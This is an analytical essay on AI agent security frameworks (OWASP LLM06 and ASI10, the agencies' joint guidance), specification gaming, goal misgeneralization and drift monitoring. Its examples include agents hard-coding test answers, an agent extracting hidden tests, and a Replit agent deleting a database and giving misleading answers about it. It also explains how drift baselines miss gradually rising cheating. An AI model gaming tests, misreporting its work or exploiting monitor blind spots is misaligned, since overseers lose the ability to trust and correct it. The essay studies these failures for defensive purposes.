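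The rules can still be useful. Mazeika says instructions like "Do your own work" can sometimes manage cheating effectively, since developers have made models very eager to follow instructions. He adds that imprecise wording can have unintended consequences, and that smarter models may find new ways around the restrictions. METR also believes a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. This suggests that a few plain prohibitions are worth writing, but it gives no reason to think a longer list would eventually be complete.

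The agencies recommend an allow list for an agent's tools, which avoids part of the problem by blocking anything nobody has approved. If Andrew's agent could have canceled only his own bookings, the stranger would have kept their place. The bookings months ahead would still have gone through, because Andrew wanted the agent to be able to make bookings. A strict allow list also removes some of the reason for using an agent, which the agencies describe as a system that can accomplish "underspecified objectives".

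A defender of the agencies' approach can reply that the list only has to cover the cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and a company can usually identify those on its own systems. The guidance calls for human approval of system resets, deletion of critical records and other actions where an error would be serious, and for holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A reviewer can recognize a bad shortcut that they would never have thought to prohibit. And if the agent handles only low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise, any mistake that review misses should do little harm.

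I think this reply mostly succeeds for a company's own servers.

It is weaker when the agent acts on someone else's. Few lists of expensive actions would include canceling a gym reservation, but the cancellation harmed a stranger who had no say. Small actions can also add up, and the agencies warn that agents may chain them in unanticipated sequences.

The Australian Signals Directorate's August notice partly covers this. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users or third-party services may be involved. Andrew would then have seen the cancellation before it happened and very likely refused it. But every gym booking involves a third-party service, so he would also have had to approve each ordinary booking, even though he had wanted the agent to take over the chore of booking classes.

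## Excessive agency: placing the fault in permissions

OWASP also recommends that people approve an agent's riskier actions, but its reasoning does not depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* is the sixth entry in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main security risks in systems built on language models. It uses "agency" to mean a system's ability to call functions and act on other software through extensions, which vendors also call tools, skills or plugins.

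In OWASP's description, something makes a large language model (LLM) malfunction, the model produces an "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" output, and the system around it turns that output into a harmful action. OWASP places the vulnerability in the last step, defining excessive agency as whatever allows the action, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Read literally, this covers an uncompromised model with a misaligned objective, since the definition doesn't require an attacker or exclude any cause of malfunction.

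The causes OWASP lists are narrower than its definition. Its "common triggers" are hallucination and prompt injection. Hallucination means that the model makes something up, either because a harmless prompt was badly written or because the model performs poorly. Injected instructions can come from a malicious user, a compromised extension or a compromised peer agent. A misaligned objective is not on the list. A "poorly-performing model" comes closest, but the CoinRun agent performed very well at an unintended goal, running to the right. Even "malfunction" is an awkward word for a model that games its reward, because the model is doing what training taught it to do. OWASP doesn't claim that the list is complete, but someone who works from it will picture a model that is either making things up or under attack.

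The root causes are all in the system around the model. Excessive functionality means that an extension can do things the application doesn't need. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks an extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means that an extension has more access to another system than it needs. For example, an extension that only has to read a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records, or an extension that serves one user logs in with an account that can open everybody's files. Excessive autonomy means that nothing independently checks a high-impact action before it happens.

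"Excessive" therefore has two meanings. Functionality and permissions are excessive when they allow actions the task doesn't need, and the remedy is to stop allowing those actions. Autonomy is excessive when the system acts without a check, even though the task may need the action.

Excess permissions can be found before the model misbehaves. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, counts a read-only feature that connects with write credentials as a finding before the tester has sent any malicious input. By contrast, finding a misaligned objective usually means running the model through many situations, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

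### The mailbox assistant

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming email. The assistant needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

OWASP gives a fix for each root cause. The developer removes the excess functionality by using an extension that can only read mail. The developer removes the excess permissions by connecting to the mail service through OAuth, a standard way of giving one program limited access to another, and requesting read-only access. The user removes the excess autonomy by reviewing every message the assistant drafts and pressing "send" personally. OWASP adds that limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage, but it classes such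 limits and logging as measures that do not prevent excessive agency.

The fixes overlap. If the developer keeps the wrong plugin but connects it with read-only access, the mail service will still reject any attempt to send. The fixes also work when there is no attacker. If the developer had trained the assistant to keep down the number of unanswered messages, it might start sending people empty replies, and read-only access would stop that too.

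An email assistant with read-only access can still write misleading summaries. If it learned to produce summaries its user likes, it might leave out bad news. An attacker could also send an email instructing it to describe the bank's fraud warning as spam. Both harms require only the abilities to read mail and write summaries, which the assistant needs to do its job.

### From sixth place to third

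The list first appeared in 2023. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at that point. The third edition, published in August 2026, ranks excessive agency third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

This edition was the first to use data as well as opinion. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote still made up three-quarters of the ranking, and the incident data made up one-quarter. The project leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote, but they did not want one year of noisy data to override hundreds of practitioners.

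The weights matter a lot for some entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if incidents alone had set the ranking. OWASP says companies work hard to block it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any risk that rarely appears in the data. Excessive agency doesn't need this defense. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the project, calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

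The entry counts incidents regardless of cause, so an agent that obeyed an attacker and an agent that gamed its target would each add one to the count. The rise is therefore not evidence about models' goals. Jeremy London of Keeper Security gave ReversingLabs a simpler explanation. Most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become normal, so more systems could do damage whether or not any model had become worse.

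The definition has barely changed. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the 2026 entry has the same "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" and the same root causes as in 2025. That account, HackerDNA's and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) do not mention a misaligned objective among the triggers. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* does report that the entry now refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agents when the model is an actor in its own right. All three are short summaries, so OWASP may have added a misaligned objective that they leave out. The trigger list in the 2026 entry itself would show whether it did.

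The project leaders' main advice suggests they had in mind models that are misled. They tell readers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. "Fooled" doesn't quite describe a model that games its objective, since such a model may understand its situation perfectly. Wilson's wording in the September announcement is a bit broader, since he speaks of assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", but "fail" doesn't quite describe an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal either.

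Shorter descriptions tend to leave out the malfunctioning model that OWASP's definition includes and mention only the access granted. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, explains excessive agency as the risk created when AI systems receive more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to app builders on its Android Developers site, likewise identifies the core issue as actions whose scope is too broad and poorly controlled.

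### The insider and the firewall logs

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners does something similar, surprisingly, in its section on behavior risks, which it defines as the ways in which agents "may act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". The section's first example is an insider who gets a patching agent to delete firewall logs.

The scenario fits OWASP's entry almost exactly. The organization gave the agent broad write access across the file system, but the agent did not need access to the logs to install the patch. OWASP also recommends that an agent act with the permissions of the person giving the order. The insider was not in the privileged IT group and could not delete the logs directly, so under this rule the agent could not have deleted them on the insider's behalf.

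In their section on privilege risks, the agencies call this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted agent that someone misuses to do what they could not do themselves. So the first illustration of a behavior risk is a privilege risk with an attacker added. It fits the last part of the agencies' definition, about becoming exploitable, but readers learn little from it about an agent that acts unexpectedly by itself.

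In the guidance, the agencies use "privilege compromise" to mean that an agent gains more access than its function requires, which a simple misconfiguration can cause. One of their examples of overly broad permissions is an email assistant that can write to any inbox, though nobody has hijacked it. A passage about privilege compromise may therefore concern a model that hasn't been compromised.

The patching agent could delete the firewall logs even if no insider were involved. Suppose the IT team tells the agent to keep every disk less than 80% full, and it deletes the logs because they are the largest files it can find. This is specification gaming. The fix from the original scenario, allowing the agent to write only to the folders where software is installed, would protect the logs here too.

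But like the uptime agent, this one can still pursue its target with the permissions it has left. It might delete the old installers, which the company would need to undo a bad patch. Replacing old software files is part of a patching agent's job, so the company can't simply take that ability away.

### A coding agent with nothing to spare

A hypothetical case in which an agent has no more agency than its task needs shows more clearly what the entry leaves out. A company sells subscriptions, and its software miscalculates the refund when a customer cancels early. The company tells a coding agent to fix the calculation and to keep working until the tests pass. The tests check the refund for customers who cancel after 10, 20 and 30 days. The agent adds three lines that return the expected amounts for those days and leaves the faulty formula in place for all the others. Every test passes, but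 a customer who cancels after 11 days still gets the wrong refund.

The agent could edit files in one repository, which holds this program's code. It had no access to the internet, the customer database or the servers that run the finished software. It needed to edit the code to do the job, so G and N are the same set and it had no excess permissions.

HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition recommends checking an agent before deployment for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from untrusted sources and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three is in danger, and removing any one of them blocks the most damaging attacks. The mailbox assistant had all three. The coding agent passes this check too, because it reads only the company's own code and can't contact anyone. An attacker would have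 a hard time reaching it, but it produced the wrong refunds without an attacker's help.

Tighter permissions can't solve this because of a limit in access rules that has little to do with AI. An access rule typically depends on who is asking, what they want to access and which operation they want to perform. An honest repair and the three fake lines are both (agent, refund file, write), so a rule that uses only these three facts must permit both or block both. To tell them apart, the rule would have to check whether the new code calculates refunds correctly. That requires knowing what the code is for, which OWASP's definition sets aside.

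Permissions still help a little. The agent could have cheated more crudely by rewriting the tests, which the company can prevent by making the test files read-only. The company can also keep some tests where the agent can't see them, and a hidden test for day 11 would have caught the fake. But coding agents often have to write tests, which puts the test files back into N. Hidden tests are not always safe either, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code in one of its tasks.

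The remaining root cause, autonomy, is the only one that does not depend on the agent having more than it needs. OWASP asks for a person's approval before high-impact actions. A company might not class a change to one file as high-impact, and if it does, the reviewer will see a short change and a full set of passed tests. A careful reviewer who reads the code will notice three oddly specific numbers. The review works because the reviewer knows the code has to handle customers cancelling on any day and checks it against that purpose. Someone who only checks that the agent stayed inside its repository will approve the change.

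A reviewer who has read about specification gaming will wonder whether the agent satisfied the tests without doing the work, while one who has read only about excessive agency will check the access settings, which are fine. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by Mend.io, a company that sells checks on AI-written code, gives advice that fits the first reviewer. When an agent repairs a security flaw, Mend.io recommends asking whether the vulnerable path still exists, and not only whether the input that exposed the flaw has stopped working, since an agent can pass the second check by blocking that one input.

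Other entries on OWASP's lists nearly cover the refund case. "Misinformation" in the 2026 edition includes incorrect or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a decision or an agent's action, and it doesn't require an attacker. The agent's report that all the tests passed was misleading, so the entry arguably applies. But Infosecurity Magazine says the causes of misinformation include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data, and the agent's report may have had none of these causes. Kroll, a consultancy that uses the numbering from before 2025, describes an older entry called "overreliance", in which people trust a model's output too much. In Kroll's example, which is almost the same as the refund case, someone asks a model for code and deploys it without checking. Under that entry, the company would be at fault for believing the tests.

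### Who has to fix it

"Developer" in OWASP's entry means the person who builds an application and connects the model to other software, not the company that trained the model. All eight of the entry's preventive measures, from minimizing extensions to filtering inputs, are jobs for those who build the application or run the systems it connects to. The entry lists a poorly performing model among the triggers, but none of the measures involves improving the model.

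One objection is that the term shifts responsibility from the model's developer to the deployer, the company that puts the model to use. Every harmful action requires a permission that some deployer granted, so a vendor whose model fakes its repairs can point to the customer's settings or failure to review the code. This is also inefficient, because the vendor could correct the reward once, whereas each customer must guard against the behavior separately. And if customers file their reports under permissions, the vendor may never learn that the reward was wrong.

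Defenders of OWASP's approach can reply that deployers can act only on what they control. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login and access software, told ReversingLabs that the recommendation is sound because it moves the problem to a layer security teams control. Nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but a permission can work the same way every time even though the model does not. Mend.io adds that a vendor should not check its own model's work, because a checker built on the same model shares its blind spots. Both companies sell what they recommend, but their arguments don't depend on that.

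The reply is right about the mailbox and the firewall logs. In each case, somebody granted access that the task did not need, and a better model would not have justified that access.

It works much less well for the refunds. The deployer had already granted the minimum permissions, so the only measure left in OWASP's entry is to review the agent's work more closely. The deployer therefore carries the most blame in the case where it has the least left to correct. The reply also understates what deployers control. They choose which model to buy and which tasks to give it. They can ask the vendor how it tests for specification gaming and send it any examples they find. OWASP's entry lists none of these measures, although a company can take them all without seeing how the vendor trained the model.

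Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, rejects this framing and told ReversingLabs that the cure for excessive agency is "more agency — pointed at the right thing". He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance because it is new each time the agent runs, and that restricting the agent also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He would instead put the effort into feedback that detects a failure quickly, finds its cause and lets the system adapt.

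With the phrase "the right thing", he brings back the goal that OWASP's definition leaves out, and he is right that permissions can't supply it. But the coding agent had feedback from tests, and it passed them without fixing the refunds. Giving it more freedom would have helped only if someone had first noticed that passing the tests and paying the right refund were different goals. The company that lost money on day 11 is well placed to notice this. To get the model itself changed, the company would have to tell the vendor what it had asked for, what the tests rewarded and what the agent wrote, and a report that lists only the agent's permissions would leave all of this out.

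## Goal misgeneralization behind "unintended", "unexpected" and "rogue"

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners names specification gaming but not goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal it learned in training. The agencies describe shortcuts, over-optimization and misread requests under the heading "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". That heading sounds broad enough to include goal misgeneralization as well, but the CoinRun agent's failure doesn't match any of the three problems described.

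Other passages in the guidance cover part of the concept, and a made-up case helps show which part. A vendor trains an agent to handle employees' expense claims, rewarding it for paying claims that company policy allows and rejecting the rest. People check every decision, so the reward is correct. But in the training data, all the allowed claims, and no others, happened to have receipts. The agent learned to pay claims that have receipts, which earned it the full reward.

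At a customer's office, an employee submits a hotel bill in yen from a family holiday. The agent reads the Japanese, converts the total correctly and pays. If asked, it says the bill was for a holiday, and it can quote the policy that excludes private travel. It also rejects a bus fare that the policy allows without a receipt. The agent can do the job it was bought for, but it is competently doing a slightly different one.

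### "Unexpected" and "unintended"

The agencies use "unexpected" or "unexpectedly" about a dozen times, and in two places the word has a fairly definite meaning. They write of "unexpected or compromised behaviour" in a component, and of isolating agents in case one behaves "unexpectedly or maliciously". In both phrases, the word covers whatever goes wrong without an attacker, including the behaviour of an uncompromised model with a misaligned objective. Elsewhere the agencies warn that degraded or unusual performance could indicate compromise, so a reader who follows that advice will respond to a strange payment by looking for an intruder.

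"Unexpected" describes the observer rather than the agent's goal. In the autumn, everyone happened to file proper claims with receipts attached, so the agent didn't surprise the finance manager, even though it already had the wrong goal. She was surprised in January when it paid for the holiday. By March she knew that it paid anything with a receipt, so nothing it did was unexpected any more, but its goal hadn't changed.

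Goal misgeneralization describes what an agent has learned to pursue, so it can be used to predict what the agent will do next. If the agent paid for a holiday because it learned to pay any claim with a receipt, it will also pay for a new bicycle with a receipt and reject a bus fare without one. Someone who records only an "unexpected payment for a holiday" will probably add a rule against holidays and fail to anticipate these other errors.

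"Unintended" is a better word because it defines the behavior by contrast with what somebody wanted, but it covers both a lack of skill and a wrong goal. An agent that misread yen as dollars would also make unintended payments, and the vendor could fix that by making it better at reading bills. The expense agent already reads bills correctly. The agencies also use "unintended" for permissions that an agent inherits by mistake, which have nothing to do with goals.

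### The passages that come closest

Under "Emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour", the agencies describe abilities that designers did not program, opaque decision-making, agents whose interactions become unstable, and tools chained in unforeseen sequences. None of this requires an attacker, so the passage could cover goal misgeneralization, but its examples describe different problems. The expense agent has no new abilities, works alone, uses its tools in the usual order, and is easy to predict once someone has worked out its goal. A reader who takes this passage to be about goal misgeneralization will look for it in large, complicated systems, although researchers found it in a simple video game.

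The advice to test "edge cases beyond typical training conditions" is much closer. Langosco and colleagues did roughly this when they moved the coin. The agencies also want evaluators to change the agent's tools, access to resources, level of autonomy and the presence of other agents. They rightly address all this advice to developers and vendors, since a customer who has never seen the training data cannot know what lies beyond it.

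But the agencies tell evaluators to use threat models to define these scenarios. A threat model for an expense agent would begin with fraud and lead to one very good test, a genuine-looking receipt for something the policy forbids. It would be unlikely to lead to a test of the honest bus fare, which threatens nobody. The bus fare is also too ordinary to be much of an edge case, even though the vendor's training data lacked claims of that kind.

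The evaluators also have to interpret the result. Suppose they include both claims and the agent gets both wrong. If they just record two errors, the vendor may conclude that the agent needs more practice with expense policies. To find the wrong goal, someone has to ask what the errors have in common, then test pairs of claims that are identical except for the receipt. If the decision changes with the receipt and not with the policy, the evaluators have found the wrong goal. The guidance has no step for identifying the goal behind a failed test.

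Several of the agencies' other recommendations would help less than they seem to:

- **Active learning.** The agencies recommend exposing agents to "high uncertainty inputs" in order to discover unexpected behavior. Active learning typically selects the cases a model is least sure about. The expense agent may be quite sure about the holiday, because the receipt is right there.
- **Escalation.** An agent that stops and asks a person in uncertain scenarios has the same blind spot. It will ask about a smudged receipt and pay for the holiday without asking.
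- **Rollback.** The agencies advise reverting to "known-good agent behaviours" when an agent becomes unpredictable. Last month's version of the expense agent has the same goal. It looked good because nobody had yet sent it a holiday bill.

Phased deployment, which the agencies strongly recommend, raises a harder problem. They advise starting with limited access and using continuous evaluation to decide when to give the agent more. Say the company tries the expense agent in one department, where the staff file tidy claims, and sees no errors for three months. This is good evidence that the agent can read bills and do arithmetic, but hardly any evidence about its goal, because "follow the policy" and "pay for receipts" led to the same decision every time. Extending the agent to every department then creates the new situation in which the two goals lead to different decisions.

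Phases are still worth having because they limit the damage from the first mistakes, and a company that re-evaluates the agent after each extension should notice the problem with the holidays fairly soon. But a clean record in the first department doesn't justify checking less in the second.

### Who counts as a rogue agent

The agencies' passage headed "Rogue agents" is about a single compromised agent that spreads false information to other agents and exploits their trust. It lists routes to compromise, including supply chain tampering, stolen credentials and manipulated models, and treats them all as attacks. The agencies place the passage under structural risks, not behavior risks. In ordinary English, an agent that pursues its own goal rather than its owner's could be called rogue, but the expense agent is not rogue in the agencies' sense, because nobody compromised it.

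The same guidance recommends OWASP's list for agents as further reading, where "rogue" is harder to define. OWASP (2025) published the list on 9 December, and its tenth entry is "Rogue Agents", or ASI10, after the project's Agentic Security Initiative. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, sums up ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". In the same summary, most of the other entries start with something done to the agent, such as a hidden prompt, a leaked credential or a poisoned memory, while ASI10 is the one about what the agent does by itself.

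*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck from the following month, gives two versions. A slide marked "Release Candidate" describes "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from intended goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. A later slide describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and acts independently.

Whether ASI10 covers goal misgeneralization depends on whether its wording uses "malicious" or "misaligned". The expense agent is certainly misaligned, but it isn't compromised, and it would be strange to call it malicious, whether that means someone built it to do harm or that it wishes anyone ill. ASI10 therefore covers the agent only under the wording that uses "misaligned".

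OWASP's published definition probably kept the draft's narrower wording, with the broader wording coming from the way the list's leaders explain it. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson from a software security company, also defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised". It adds that the concern is the loss of "behavioral integrity" after the agent begins to diverge, not the intrusion that started it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary of the entry, makes that second point in almost the same words. The two companies are unlikely to have arrived at such similar phrasing separately, so both are probably following OWASP's entry.

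The standard example that OWASP's leaders use for a rogue agent doesn't fit the narrower wording very well. Both the launch post and the slides cite a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Sotiropoulos, it hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. He mentions no attacker, so the agencies would have no reason to call this agent rogue unless an investigation found an attacker.

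This evidence doesn't justify calling the Replit case goal misgeneralization. An agent that wrongly believes it was given a maintenance task is mistaken about a fact, which is closer to a failure of skill. Evidence of a wrong goal would have to show the agent pursuing the same unintended end in other situations too, and a single deletion can't show that.

### How far the vendors stretch the entry

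PointGuard AI's summary allows both readings. It says an attack can start the divergence, but it also lists reward hacking and describes an agent that deletes production backups because this is the most effective way to cut costs. That agent is gaming its specification without any attacker's involvement, since deleting the backups does cut costs.

Among these accounts, Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* translates ASI10 most fully into alignment terms, but even it omits goal misgeneralization. Zealynx, which sells security audits, describes ASI10 as the threat that remains when no attacker is steering the agent. In its account, ASI10 includes reward hacking, specification gaming, deceptive alignment and a gradual growth in what the agent assumes it may do.

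The omission leaves a gap in the audit. Zealynx's first test compares what the agent is rewarded for with what the operator considers safe and successful. The expense agent would pass because its vendor rewarded it for following the policy. Another test gives the agent long tasks in which the fastest route to completion conflicts with policy. But the expense agent isn't taking a shortcut, since it can already recite the relevant line and checking the policy would take almost no effort. Neither test checks whether an agent rewarded for the right behavior learned something else.

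On the surface, Snyk's main example is much more like goal misgeneralization. A fictional agent called Indexer maintains a company's internal search engine. It reads a planted document, written like an ordinary memo, which claims that engagement is the strongest sign of a document's value. Indexer treats this as guidance about its job and applies it to everything it processes afterwards. Security advisories fall in the rankings because few people open them, and a compliance review then misses a known vulnerability. Each of Indexer's actions is within its permissions, and investigators find no exploit or policy violation.

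Like the expense agent, Indexer is skilled and has a stable wrong goal, but its goal came from a memo, so the repair is different. Indexer's owner can remove the memo and restore the agent to its state before it read it. Removing the memo alone may not be enough, because rogue behavior can outlast its original source, as PointGuard AI notes. This repair wouldn't work for the expense agent, which has no memo to remove and no earlier state worth restoring.

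Snyk sums up the risk by asking whether the agent is "still being the thing we authorized". This is a better question than whether the agent had permission, and it brings the agent's purpose back into a security check. But "still" implies that the agent once had the right goal. The expense agent never did, so a check for changes since installation will find none.

One of Snyk's remedies avoids this assumption. For agents that rank or filter information, Snyk recommends regularly testing whether important categories, such as the security policies, can still be found, and reviewing a sample of what the agent has pushed down. For expenses, the equivalent would be comparing a sample of paid and rejected claims with the policy. This would catch the wrong goal wherever it came from, because it checks the agent's results against their purpose rather than against the agent's past behavior.

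In an earlier series on "rogue AI", the security company Trend Micro named the types of rogue by cause. Malicious rogues are built to attack, while subverted ones may result from poisoned training data or injected prompts. The third type is accidental, and would include the expense agent. Trend Micro also points out that accidental risk often stems from a weakness that is neither an OWASP vulnerability nor an attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. A company that works through those lists could therefore miss it. "Accidental" is still a broad word that presumably includes incompetence, but it at least makes clear that there is no attacker to look for.

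"Rogue agent" has so many meanings that a reader can infer little about the cause of a failure from the term alone. A reader who finds it in a contract or a risk register should check which attack routes, if any, are listed with it. A reference to ASI10 alone does not show that the writer meant uncompromised models.

### The case for a broad label

The agencies end their guidance by advising organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They have good reason to be vague, because a list of failures includes only those that somebody has already described. A list drawn up in 2019 would have had no entry called goal misgeneralization, but an organization that had prepared for unexpected behavior in general would still have had some protection.

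Snyk gives a relevant example that involves no language model. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital updated its software but left dormant code from 2003 on one server. The system began to trade in ways nobody intended and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. There was no attacker, and every trade was valid and authorized. No alignment term fits the failure well, because the old code had no learned goal and was not gaming a target. A limit on losses or a fast way to switch the system off would still have helped, without anyone having to classify the failure first.

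This is a strong argument about containment. A daily cap on payments would similarly limit what the expense agent could lose, but it would not stop the agent from rejecting bus fares. Containment is designed to stop an agent from acting, and rejecting a claim looks like caution. Small errors in ordinary decisions may also never add up to enough to trigger an alarm, even if the agent makes them every day.

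The argument is weaker as a guide to testing, because "assume unexpected behavior" doesn't suggest a particular experiment. With the concept of goal misgeneralization, an evaluator can look for two things that always went together in training, separate them, and see which one the agent follows. This test is easy to explain, and a vendor can act on it without much theory. It won't find every case, since the vendor has to think of the right pair and training data contains many things that go together.

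Guidance can use a broad label alongside narrower ones. The agencies' document includes "specification gaming" as well as a general warning about unexpected behavior, and the narrower term gives developers something definite to test for. The general warning is worth keeping because it covers failures that nobody has yet classified, but that doesn't justify leaving out goal misgeneralization, which researchers had classified about five years before the guidance appeared.

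## Behavioral drift and goal drift

A monitor can flag behavior as unexpected only if it has a record of normal behavior. In anomaly detection, security teams usually make that record, called a baseline, by observing a system while it works normally. For example, they might record how often an agent calls each of its tools in its first month. The monitor then measures how far current behavior is from the baseline and raises an alert when the distance passes a threshold. This catches behavioral drift, a change in what the agent observably does. Goal drift, a change in the objective the agent pursues, is harder to see.

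The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring for both behavioral drift and goal drift. They advise operators to use "rules or behavioural baselines" to identify unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses. In a separate recommendation, they advise monitoring for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objectives against "approved baseline specifications" before it acts. They also recommend auditing privileges for drift and checking for data drift, so a reader can't tell from the word "drift" alone what is supposed to be changing.

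### Measuring the distance from a baseline

One common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Agent Drift* (2026), which proposes a 12-part index of an agent's stability, uses it to compare the settings an agent gives its tools in different periods. For a set of possible actions, let qᵢ be the share of action i in the baseline and pᵢ its share now. The divergence of the current frequencies from the baseline is

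D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If no share has changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. Any change makes the total positive.

Suppose a company sets its alert threshold at 0.05. Its coding agent has cheated on 3% of tasks since its first day, for instance by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. The baseline already contains this cheating, so the score is 0. If the cheating rises to 5%, the score is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.03) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.97), or about 0.006. If a harmless update instead shifts the agent's use of its two search tools from 60/40 to 80/20, the score is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

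| Change since the baseline | Score | Alert at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating stays at 3% | 0 | No |
| Cheating rises from 3% to 5% | 0.006 | No |
| Cheating falls from 3% to 0% | 0.03 | No |
| Harmless change in tool use, 60/40 to 80/20 | 0.09 | Yes |

The agent that stops cheating altogether gets a drift score about five times as high as the one that cheats more. The score measures change regardless of whether it is good or bad, but the concept of drift assumes that the starting point was sound.

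Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. To catch the rise to 5%, the company would need a threshold of about 0.005, but an unchanged agent that handles 100 tasks a week would average about that score by chance. At the original threshold, the alarm doesn't go off until the agent cheats on nearly 10% of tasks.

The agencies advise lowering an agent's trust score when a monitor detects anomalous behavior, and automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In this example, the agent with the harmless update would lose trust and permissions, while the cheating agent would keep both.

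After the false alarm, the company will want to record a new baseline so that the alert stops going off, but that baseline will include whatever cheating the agent is doing by then. If the company compares each month only with the month before, cheating can go from 3% to 5%, 8%, 12% and then 18% without any monthly score reaching 0.02. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline would raise the alarm at 12%. The difference matters because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, goal drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

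Baselines work much better against hijacking, the problem security teams built them for. If an email assistant that has only ever read mail suddenly starts sending it, it has probably been hijacked, and the change is easy to detect. The formula gives an infinite score to any action that never occurred in the baseline, so in practice people replace the zeros in the baseline with small numbers. Other designs can fail to register new actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts only the tools that appeared in its training data, so it records a run that uses only new tools as a row of zeros.

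### Looking for known bad actions

The cheating example makes monitoring easier by assuming that somebody has already identified the tasks on which the agent cheated. A monitor that counts tool calls would record the agent reading files, editing them and running tests, as an honest agent would. A company that can recognize cheating well enough to count it can raise an alert for every case and ignore the baseline.

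This is a good defense of monitoring, and the agencies' phrase "rules or behavioural baselines" is compatible with it. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting drift caused by an agent's memory, likewise counts violations, such as calling a prohibited tool, separately from mere changes in the agent's actions.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, show how well direct checks can work. They gave coding agents an instruction that favored one value over another, then sent them 12 requests while comments in the code argued for the opposite value. One instruction was to save time by not rechecking login tokens. The researchers simply searched the code for the recheck, and by the ninth request GPT-5 mini was adding it in every run. The search compares the code with the instruction and not with the agent's past, so it would also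 catch an agent that disobeyed from the first request. (The agent disobeyed in favor of security here, so departing from an instruction is not always the more dangerous choice.)

But the researchers designed each constraint so that a violation would show up in the text of the code. Real cheating often doesn't, as with the three fake lines in the refund software. A match is also little evidence of why an agent broke a constraint. Even when no comments urged the agents to disobey, the search found that some increasingly ignored an instruction to put passwords in the code. An AI judge looking for deliberate violations found none, and Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents were unintentionally failing to follow the instruction.

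The company can look for cheating that no rule can describe by reviewing a random sample of finished work, as it could with the expense claims. If the agent cheats on 3% of tasks, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of cheating, though the reviewer still has to recognize it.

### Goal drift in experiments

Researchers who study goal drift write the agent's goal themselves, so they can measure drift against it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put a model in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The model then received news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders in favor of profit, though none directly told it to change its goal. Each stock served only one of the two goals.

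The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. A change in the right direction scored 0. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this score counts only changes for the worse. The researchers could identify these because they had decided in advance which purchases served the goal. The score still depends on a sound baseline, since an agent that put only 60% into the right stocks in both runs would also score 0.

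All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder test, the agents were instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on its goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

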